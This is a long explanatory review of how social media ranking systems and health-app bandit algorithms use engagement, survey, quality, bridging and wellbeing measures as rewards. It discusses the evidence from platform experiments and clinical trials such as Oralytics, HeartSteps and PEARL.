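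Nearly all of these experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stay the same. People still write posts for an audience that mostly uses ranked feeds, so a participant's chronological feed may contain posts written to do well in the ranking. As a made-up example, suppose 20% of posts would be angry if no platform ranked by engagement. With ranking, people learn that angry posts get attention, and the share rises to 30%. The ranked feed then selects the most engaging posts, so 40% of the posts people see there are angry.

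Suppose one person switches to a chronological feed, and the share of angry tweets they see falls from 40% to 30%. If everyone switched, people might eventually go back to posting as they did before ranking, and the share would fall to 20%. An experiment that switches only individuals would then measure half of the total effect. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own audit, since ranking may already have changed the tweets in their chronological baseline.

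Network effects could also change how quitting Facebook affects people. A person who quits alone may miss invitations and news that friends still share there. If the friends quit too, the benefit could be larger, because they might all find another way to keep in touch, or smaller, if the group relied on Facebook to stay together.

Changes that affect a whole population can include these effects. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) describes how Australia banned under-16s from social media without clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Australia's government has also moved to make chronological feeds the default. But when a rule applies to everyone at once, researchers have no randomly chosen group still under the old rules to compare with. They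 would have to compare Australia with other countries or with its own past, and then separate the effect of the rule from everything else that changed.

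## Rewards built from surveys, quality scores and wellbeing measures

Besides predicted clicks and replies, platforms' value models also reward posts that people would call worth their time, posts that score well for quality, and posts that people on opposing political sides like. Reports of mood or life satisfaction are closer to measuring people's welfare, but they arrive too late and vary too much for a program to learn from them post by post.

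### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Metz's article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal documents, reports that Facebook users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less in late 2017 than before. That December, the company planned to rank its News Feed by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced the News Feed change in January 2018 and presented it as good for people's wellbeing. Fortune (2018) reported that product teams would now aim to help people interact rather than find relevant content. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, promised more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation. Axios reported that comments and similar responses would replace time spent as the measure of success.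 At the end of the month, Zuckerberg said that the changes had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. Facebook treated the fall as a sign that the changes were working, according to Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*.

Facebook's formula counted responses because the program could not measure whether a conversation meant anything to the people in it. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a written comment, depending on its length. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

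Suppose a holiday photo gets 60 likes and three short comments, while a post about immigration gets 15 likes, ten angry reactions, three reshares and 12 short comments. The photo gets more responses (63 to 40), but the formula gives it 105 points and the immigration post 260. A short insulting comment earns the same 15 points as a short congratulatory one.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the effect in an email that The Wall Street Journal (2021) later described. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, the company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

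Facebook defended the change and blamed partisan divisions on history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Those divisions are older than the News Feed, but that doesn't answer Peretti's complaint about the posts the formula promoted.

In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new ranking with a holdback group that had gone without it for six months. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the survey found no difference in general wellbeing. In a holdback test the same year, the new ranking led 0.5% more people to report the highest level of satisfaction.

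The wellbeing result is informative because the survey was large. It had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 SD if half the respondents were in the holdback group, or about 0.03 SD if only a tenth were. Any average effect on people reading the new feed was therefore probably tiny. However, the comparison leaves out effects that reached both groups, such as publishers writing more divisive posts because the formula rewarded them.

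Facebook later reversed parts of the formula. By September 2020, an emoji reaction earned between 0 and 2 points. In 2021, the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up the feed.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they name a reward after wellbeing. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users for 30 days and trained a program to help them recover from negative emotions. The program inferred emotions from behaviour, labelling steady viewing with a lot of interaction "happy" and a lot of scrolling with little watching "stressed". In the simulation, more time watching and scrolling was among the strongest causes of being "happy" the next day. A program that pursued this kind of happiness on a real platform might learn to keep people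 watching.

### Asking people about single posts

A more direct approach is to ask users through item-level surveys, which show a small random sample of them a question about one post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Engineers then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer about every other post. The predicted answer goes into the value model with a weight, as a predicted like does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were already doing this.

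Most likes and comments come from a small share of users. A survey of randomly sampled users can also reach people who read without reacting, and it is harder to manipulate because nobody can volunteer to answer.

The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers would get actual answers only about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. A small improvement can still be worth having across a whole feed, but the survey term will often be wrong about a particular person and post. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat pictures may do badly on politics.

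Sparse survey answers make this problem worse. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that surveys have improved video recommendations, but that biased survey samples and some users' limited history on the platform remain problems.

Answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants had found that people answer significantly differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales, so YouTube offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

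Even so, a weak prediction can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer the "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

People can also give an opinion without being asked, by hiding a post or marking it as unwanted, but they seldom do. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it used a model trained on these signals to rank posts, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. Unlike a random survey, these buttons can be manipulated, because a group can report or hide posts it wants fewer people to see. Some platforms cap the influence of such signals or give less weight to users who abuse them.

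### A question about coming back

A company that cares about retention might prefer a survey question that predicts it. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, who all work at Meta, tested one that asks people how likely they are to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, each given right after the person saw a recommended video. Other people answered either "Was this video worth your time?" or a question about how well the video matched their interests.

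The researchers then predicted whether each person would watch videos again the next day. A model that used only behaviour, video details and demographics was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other questions improved the predictions significantly.

To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability p that a given person would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. They left the neutral answers out of the training data. The estimate then adjusts the video's existing score S:

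$$S' = \begin{cases} S + \alpha & \text{if } p > 0.76 \\ S - \beta\,(0.38 - p) & \text{if } p < 0.38 \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here α and β are positive numbers that engineers tune. The researchers were more cautious about promoting videos than about demoting them. They set the upper threshold so that about 80% of promoted videos would get a favourable answer, and the lower one so that about 60% of demoted videos would get an unfavourable answer. Up to two in five demoted videos may therefore be ones the person would have come back for.

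In a 14-day randomised test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, though the margin of error extends almost to zero. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

Bakhshi and colleagues present the method as centred on users, and the fall in complaints partly supports that. But the question is about what people expect to do, not whether they will be glad they did it. Someone who finds an app hard to put down could truthfully answer "very likely". "Worth your time" is closer to a measure of benefit, but it did not help to predict the next day's visit. A company that chooses its survey questions by how well they predict retention could therefore reject the ones that best measure whether people benefit. The study covers only next-day returns and a two-week test, so it does not establish longer-run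 value to users, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Quality scores and the clickbait holdback

A quality score rates the post itself, so it is the same for every viewer. Paid raters, a model trained on their judgments, or a simple rule may assign it. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. In January 2018, Facebook began to favour news publications that its users rated as trustworthy, as Mosseri (2018) announced in *News Feed FYI*. The ranking formula adds or subtracts points for quality, so a post with a poor score needs more predicted engagement to reach the same place in the feed.

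Such scores usually reduce engagement at first. Facebook tested this by giving a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. The terms against clickbait and pages full of adverts made the most difference. After one month, people in the group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

YouTube saw the same reversal sooner. Three weeks after it lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5%. By three months, watch time had recovered, and it then rose above that of a holdback group.

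The results of a two-week launch test would have favored keeping the clickbait at both companies. The likely explanation is that clickbait erodes trust, which takes months to show. This is an inference, because the holdbacks measured activity and not trust. Random assignment does rule out initial differences between users as the explanation. These tests are good evidence that some quality scores serve a platform's long-run interest, but because they measured use, they provide little evidence about whether people were better off.

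A quality score fails when its rule misses something a human judge would notice, and people who profit from the feed look for such gaps. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly copied material that had already done well. A score for originality can catch exact copies, but page owners can get around it by altering the copies slightly.

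Raters may also disagree about what counts as quality. This is a bigger problem for political arguments than for spam, because a low score for an argument may reflect the rater's own views.

### Approval from opposed groups

Ranking systems can reduce the influence of any one side by rewarding posts that people on different sides approve of, which researchers call bridging. In 2020, Facebook found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. X uses a similar rule to decide which corrections, called Community Notes, to show on posts.

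The arithmetic differs from that of an ordinary value model. One research team scored posts from 1 to 5 by how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find them, and used the lower of the two scores:

$$B = \min(s_D,\, s_R)$$

A post that scores 5 with Democrats and 1 with Republicans has a total of 6, the same as a post that scores 3 with each. Under the bridging rule, the first post gets 1 and the second gets 3. Enthusiasm on one side can't make up for dislike on the other, as it can in a weighted sum of reactions.

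Bridging has weaknesses. Posts that both sides approve of can still be bland or wrong. Also, few posts have enough readers from both groups to measure approval directly, so a program has to predict it. The team above used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to predict both scores and did not systematically validate the predictions.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment that measured agreement and accuracy separately. 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs on these topics before and after reading a feed of three posts. In some cases, posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of brought the two sides closer together. Posts chosen as likely to improve the group's accuracy made its factual judgments more accurate than random or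 engagement-ranked posts did.

A feed of posts approved by the reader's own side left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated it as more "insightful". A platform that asked "Was this insightful?" and rewarded the answer would have chosen that feed. Reading three posts is very different from months of ordinary use, but the experiment shows that honest survey answers can mislead a platform.

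### Five alternative rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of alternative rewards. The experiment tested five ranking programs, three from a competition among researchers and two chosen by the organisers. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top of their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds to the researchers' server, which rearranged the posts or replaced some of them. A control group's feeds went through the same server unchanged. The experiment began before the 2024 US election and ran for six months with 9,386 people.

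The table gives effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level. A negative number is an improvement for polarization but a worsening for experience.

| Ranker | What it does | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
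| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that score well for both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
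| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effect on polarization is small. On a 0-to-100 scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The estimates suggest that roughly half of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

The study measured experience with questions about the previous two weeks, such as whether participants had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, or seen anything that affected them negatively. Treated participants reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because news can be depressing and posts that contradict people's assumptions can be unpleasant. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a commentary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge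 team, adds that the team had no chance to test and refine the rankers with users first.

The evidence that experience worsened is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The study had about ten main outcomes, so at least one was fairly likely to cross the 5% threshold by chance. Judging by the published standard errors, only the effect on experience would remain significant after a strict correction for this. Similar results from other experiments make the polarization finding more credible.

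The researchers measured wellbeing with five questions about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life. Wellbeing changed by −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03.

Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These are changes of roughly 7% to 11%, because participants used the sites on a computer for only a few minutes a day. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced use by half a minute a day. The rise on X suggests that a platform's existing formula may not maximise time spent, and that a less divisive feed doesn't necessarily reduce it. However, participants on X also reported worse experiences.

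Several features of the study limit how widely its results apply. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on phones. About 17,000 people installed it and only 3,739 answered the final survey, though dropout was similar in every group. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because less polarized people would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because it experimented on individuals.

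### Feeds with less hostility

Showing people fewer hostile posts has had a clearer effect on their feelings about political opponents. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day study of 1,256 X users in summer 2024. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the researchers moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra flagged posts to others'.

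People who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, but the two opposite changes support each other. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. With fewer flagged posts, they reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, out of 100. When Piccardi and colleagues asked afterwards about the whole week, they found no significant difference in emotions. Reposting rates, liking rates and time on X did not change significantly either, though the study could have missed small changes.

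Brady and colleagues took another approach on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They randomly assigned 2,000 people to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific accounts.

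Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. The third feed reduced toxic and outraged content compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

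This result appears to conflict with the worse experiences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. However, Brady's team compared its feed with an engagement ranker it had built itself, while Stray's team competed with commercial feeds that companies had refined for years. The measures also differed, since someone can enjoy a platform and still be badly affected by something on it. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a more politically mixed platform.

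### Why ranking rarely moves wellbeing by 0.05 SD

Participants in the workshop on ranking signals agreed that changes to a feed typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD. A ranking change affects only part of what people give up when they leave, and if it brought half the benefit, the gain would be 0.03 SD.

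Effects that small are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, an experiment needs about this many people in each:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^{2}}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) takes about 6,300 people per group, and detecting one of 0.02 SD takes about 39,000. Surveying people beforehand as well as afterwards reduces these numbers because it removes some of the variation between people. Even so, only the largest platforms can run such tests routinely.

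An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a change improved wellbeing by 0.5 SD for the 5% of users who have an eating disorder or are otherwise vulnerable, and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.025 SD. YouTube has tried to reduce unhealthy viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average across all users.

Wellbeing makes a poor direct reward because it is hard to trace to individual actions. A contextual bandit needs a reward for each action, but someone who sees 100 posts a day will have seen 4,200 before answering a survey six weeks later, and the answer does not show which of them mattered. Sleep, work and family will also have affected the answer. A designer can look for an early signal that predicts wellbeing, but that signal is another proxy.

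Platforms have had more success with narrower questions. Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation or other problems in the previous seven days. In 2020, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, although no less common. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, negative comparison with others fell by 2% and general wellbeing did not change. A company can act on results like these without waiting for a change in life satisfaction, because reducing bullying helps people even if no wellbeing survey detects it.

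### The charge of paternalism

Critics object that such rewards replace what people choose with what designers think is good for them. The objection is strongest where designers label content. One of the eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues flagged is opposition to bipartisanship, which is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the other party is badly wrong. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker inserted only posts that passed filters against pessimism, frivolity and strong partisanship, and team members set the thresholds by judging examples.

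Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make political conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. That is a milder aim than consensus, but people disagree about which conflicts are constructive, and a protest movement may need outrage to get attention.

Brady answers differently in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), saying that the Bluesky feed made no top-down decision about content and only evened out how much each user was heard. This would avoid much of the objection, since a limit on the loudest accounts applies whatever they say. Northwestern University, however, says the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, and both of those require a judgment about content.

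Engagement rewards also depend on a company's judgments, such as Facebook's decision that a comment was worth 15 likes. Surveys can replace those judgments with users' own, but only if the company asks a fair question and accepts the answer. Workshop participants noted that a company can try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question support a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

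People could instead choose their own ranking, but on most platforms no more than a few per cent of users touch any control other than the follow button. Much depends on the default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. About two-thirds of people still reversed a default they didn't want, so a default that people can find and easily change is much less paternalistic than a formula they can't see.

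The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made people's own experience slightly worse and their attitude to opponents slightly better. The case for using such a ranker therefore has to rest on benefits to other people rather than to the user. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform that adopted such a ranker might never ask its users. Several members of the team are now building feeds that Bluesky users can select. This respects people's choices, but the most hostile users are probably the least likely to select one.

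## Bandits that send health messages

Several research groups have built phone apps in which a bandit decides when to send people a message about brushing their teeth, walking more or eating differently. The designers want to benefit the user, so they don't have to weigh that aim against a company's interest in attention. They still have to measure the benefit, and do so soon enough after each message for the bandit to learn from the result.

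### Proximal and distal outcomes

Health researchers call the long-term result they care about the distal outcome. A proximal outcome appears soon after a message and should lead to the distal one. For an app that suggests walks, the distal outcome might be fitness months later, and the proximal outcome might be the number of steps in the half hour after a suggestion.

Whether a goal or outcome is called distal or proximal depends on the study. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, give being more physically active as a distal goal and walking 7,000 steps on at least five days a week as a proximal one. But in the first study of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, the distal outcome was average daily steps over 42 days, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*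 (2020).

The reward has to use the proximal outcome because the distal one, such as an answer to a wellbeing survey, is hard to trace to individual actions. The second version of HeartSteps makes five decisions a day for 90 days. Counting steps after each decision gives the program up to 450 rewards to learn from, instead of one fitness result at the end. Commercial platforms use early signals of retention for the same reason.

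HeartSteps counts steps for 30 minutes. According to a 2021 paper with the same main title, 5 or even 15 minutes might not give people enough time to act, while over an hour, other movement could hide the effect of a suggestion to take a short break from sitting.

Even when the window is well chosen, the reward can overstate a message's benefit. Suppose a lunchtime suggestion adds 300 steps in the next half hour, and the person then skips a 300-step walk in the evening. The reward rises, but the day's total stays the same. Researchers therefore have to check the distal outcome separately.

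*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists three possible rewards for HeartSteps: the number of steps people take later, how they feel about physical activity, and their engagement with the app. Rewarding engagement would have the same problem as other engagement rewards, since someone can open a fitness app every day without walking any further.

### The Oralytics reward

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. It works with an electric toothbrush that records each session, and twice a day a contextual bandit decides whether to send an encouraging message. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, start from a score for the quality of brushing:

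$$Q = \min(B - P,\; 180)$$

Here B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. The cap of 180 means the program's reward doesn't increase if it gets people to brush for much longer than recommended.

The reward is this score minus a cost, R = Q − C, where

$$C = \begin{cases} \xi_1\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar{B} > 111\}\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar{A} > 0.5\} + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}\{\bar{A} > 0.8\} & \text{if the app sends a message} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

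The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't. B̄ is the person's average score over the past 14 brushing times, and Ā is the share of those times at which the app sent a message. Both averages give more weight to recent times, with the latest counting for about 11% and the oldest for about 4%. The first penalty applies to people who already brush well and have had messages more than about half the time. The second applies to anyone who has had them more than about 80% of the time. The researchers planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

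The table shows the reward calculation for two invented users. One brushes for 140 seconds tonight and the other for 90, and each presses too hard for 10 of those seconds.

| | Good brusher | Poor brusher |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over the past week | 130 | 40 |
| Tonight's score | 130 | 80 |
| Reward without a message | 130 | 80 |
| Reward with a message, if 40% of recent times had one | 130 | 80 |
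| Reward with a message, if 60% had one | 30 | 80 |
| Reward with a message, if 85% had one | −70 | −20 |

At 60%, a message to the good brusher would have to add more than 100 seconds to outweigh the penalty for sending it. This is impossible for someone who would score 130 without the message, because the cap leaves only 50 points to gain. Sending the same message to the poor brusher is worthwhile if it adds any time at all.

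Trella and colleagues judge the program by Q alone and call R a "surrogate reward". If Q were the reward, the bandit would favour sending a message whenever it predicted any immediate gain, whatever the effect on next week's brushing. The cost term in R stands in for the future losses that a full reinforcement learning algorithm would have to learn from data. The researchers did not expect a trial of about 72 people, with 140 decisions each, to produce enough data for that.

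The score also omits how evenly someone brushes across the mouth, so a person who brushes one side for two minutes can score 120. Evenness matters, but the toothbrush could record it only near its docking station, and in a pilot study this measurement was present for only about 82% of sessions.

### How simulation set the cost

The researchers built their simulation from the records of 13 people, none of whom had received any messages. They fitted a model of each person's ordinary brushing and added assumed effects of messages. When a simulated person had received too many, later messages lost a fifth, half or all of their effect. The effect came back after a week if the app had sent fewer messages.

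For each of these three assumptions, they ran 100 simulated trials for every pair of costs on a grid. They compared the average person's total brushing score and the score at the 25th percentile, which shows how the worst-off users fare. Setting both costs to zero gave the worst result in every comparison. The best costs were higher when people tired of messages more severely. For the worst-off users, the best value of ξ₁ was zero, because they hardly ever brushed well enough to trigger that cost. The values of 100 were a compromise between these different best values.

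This is weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems, because the researchers built in part of its advantage by making the simulated people tire of messages at exactly the thresholds that trigger it. They could use the simulation to help choose the size of the penalty, but not to find out whether real people who brush well get fed up when they receive messages for half of their brushing times.

### The delayed burden in HeartSteps

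*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence that people tire of messages. In the first HeartSteps study, of 37 adults, suggestions had less effect on walking the longer someone had been in the study, and they also seemed to have less effect on people who had recently received many.

In the second version, the reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, with no penalty subtracted. The program instead tracks a "dosage" of recent messages. At each of the day's five decision times, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision time. The dosage approaches 20 for someone who gets a message at all five times every day, and stays around 4 for someone who gets one a day. If the messages stop, the dosage halves in just under three days.

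The program then sends a suggestion with probability

$$\Pr\bigl(\Delta > \eta(X)\bigr)$$

where Δ is the immediate gain in reward from a suggestion, which the program knows only approximately, X is the dosage, and η(X) is the estimated loss of future reward from adding another message. With η at zero, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. Suppose the program estimates Δ at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If η is 0.05 at a low dosage, the program sends the suggestion 93% of the time. If η is 0.25 at a high dosage, it does so only 31% of the time.

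HeartSteps updates η every night, so its estimate of burden can change with the evidence, but it has to estimate a delayed effect from noisy step counts. Oralytics fixes its thresholds beforehand, which makes the program simpler and more stable, but a wrong threshold can't be corrected during the trial.

A designer can also set a hard limit on the number of messages. In *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used records from more than 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app to simulate runners, and allowed at most 14 notifications a week. A program trained under the limit learned to spread its messages over the week and save them for good running conditions. The results of another program, trained without the limit, dropped sharply when the researchers imposed one. Designers who intend to limit messages should therefore do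 so from the start of training.

### Results from people

The largest of these trials is PEARL, which Google ran with Fitbit users who said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 people to one of four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got messages from the same set of 155, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey, or by a reinforcement learning program. The analysis covered 7,711 people.

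| Extra daily steps in the reinforcement learning group, compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Messages chosen by fixed rules | +238 | +135 |

All the differences in the first month are statistically significant, but in the second month only the difference from no messages is. The researchers had named four second-month comparisons as primary, including those with random and fixed messages, and none was significant. So the trial is good evidence that the program got people to walk more than they would have without messages, but weaker evidence that its advantage over simpler ways of choosing messages lasts.

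A gain of 210 steps a day is roughly two minutes of walking, about 4% of what participants walked before the trial, or 0.1 SD. Because the trial measured steps over whole days, moving a walk from the evening to lunchtime could not have produced this gain. The trial did not show whether participants became healthier.

In *Personalized Glucose Management With AI*, Hotta, Kytö and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier apps for rewarding changes in behaviour and overlooking clinical results. Their app recommends a carbohydrate limit for a meal (10 to 100 grams) and a minimum length for a walk afterwards (5 to 30 minutes). The reward is higher when the person's blood glucose rises less after the meal.

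The strictest advice would usually score best if everyone obeyed it, but few people will keep a meal to 10 grams of carbohydrate. The program therefore predicts what the person will actually eat and how far they will walk, and uses that to predict their glucose. Anwar and colleagues similarly scored a film by what the viewer would end up doing.

In a pilot with six healthy people, the app first gave random recommendations, and the researchers then updated it once to personalise them. Glucose responses improved by 23% on average compared with the random recommendations. The sample was very small, and practice with the app could explain part of the change because the personalised advice came second. Glucose is also only one part of a healthy diet, and this reward would rate a plate of bacon above a bowl of lentils.

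The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report what the program learned, but not whether the patients' brushing improved overall. The program learned that an evening message helped people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds on average, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned not to message people in the morning if they were averaging about 100 seconds, had received more messages and had opened the app.

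The researchers checked these patterns against 500 simulated trials in which messages had no effect in the situation being tested. Both patterns passed this check, but a third, an apparent benefit of morning messages for poor brushers, looked like chance. The program estimates its reward, which includes the cost term, so the designers' penalty may partly explain why it was less likely to message good brushers.

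### Messages that came after the brushing

Before the Oralytics trial, participants gave their usual brushing times, and the app used these times to schedule its messages for all 70 days. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) compared the times with the toothbrush records of 69 participants. There were 1,808 half-day periods in which the app sent a message and the person brushed, and in 47.6% of them the person brushed before the message was sent.

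A late message is useless for that session, and it can also distort the reward if the program credits it with brushing that has already happened. If a message on time adds 10 seconds of brushing, but nearly half of the messages come too late to add any, the measured average gain is about 5 seconds, and the program may rate messages as hardly worth sending.

Gullapalli and colleagues predicted each person's next brushing time from earlier ones and scheduled the message somewhat before it, so that it would arrive in time but not so early that the person forgot it. On the recorded data, this raised the share of brushing sessions that followed within three hours of the scheduled time from 43% to 54%.

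### Missing data that looks like failure

A score of zero can mean that someone didn't brush or that the toothbrush failed to send its data. If data go missing equally often with and without messages, counting them as zeros mainly makes the benefit of messages look smaller. If the rates differ, the result can reverse. Suppose messages raise the average score from 80 to 85, but the system loses one session in ten after a message and none otherwise. If the lost sessions count as zeros, the average after a message falls to 76.5, and the program learns to stop sending messages.

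Oralytics stored faulty or incomplete records but kept them out of the program's updates. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, describe a different fault, which affected the sending of messages. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any messages scheduled. The program was working, but another part of the software had sent blank schedules to some phones. A learning program that treated the missing messages as delivered would have estimated their effect from brushing they could not have influenced.

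To avoid mistaking unworn trackers for inactivity, Lee and colleagues included only PEARL participants who took at least 500 steps on at least seven days in each month. This rule also excludes anyone too ill to walk that much. The final analysis kept 59% of the reinforcement learning group and 55% of the group without messages. If the excluded people differed in how active they were, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

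### Gains for people who are already active

An average reward can rise while the people who most need help get none. In a group of ten, three keen walkers who each add 1,000 steps a day raise the group's average by 300 steps, even if the other seven add nothing.

The scale of the reward affects this. Going from 100 steps to 200 adds less to a plain step count than going from 1,000 to 1,300, but it adds more than twice as much to the logarithm that HeartSteps uses. Targets can instead favor people who are already more active. Chatterjee and Avazov (2026), in *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation*, reward simulated users for meeting daily goals such as 30 minutes of activity. Under that goal alone, going from 28 minutes to 30 earns the reward, but going from none to 20 earns nothing.

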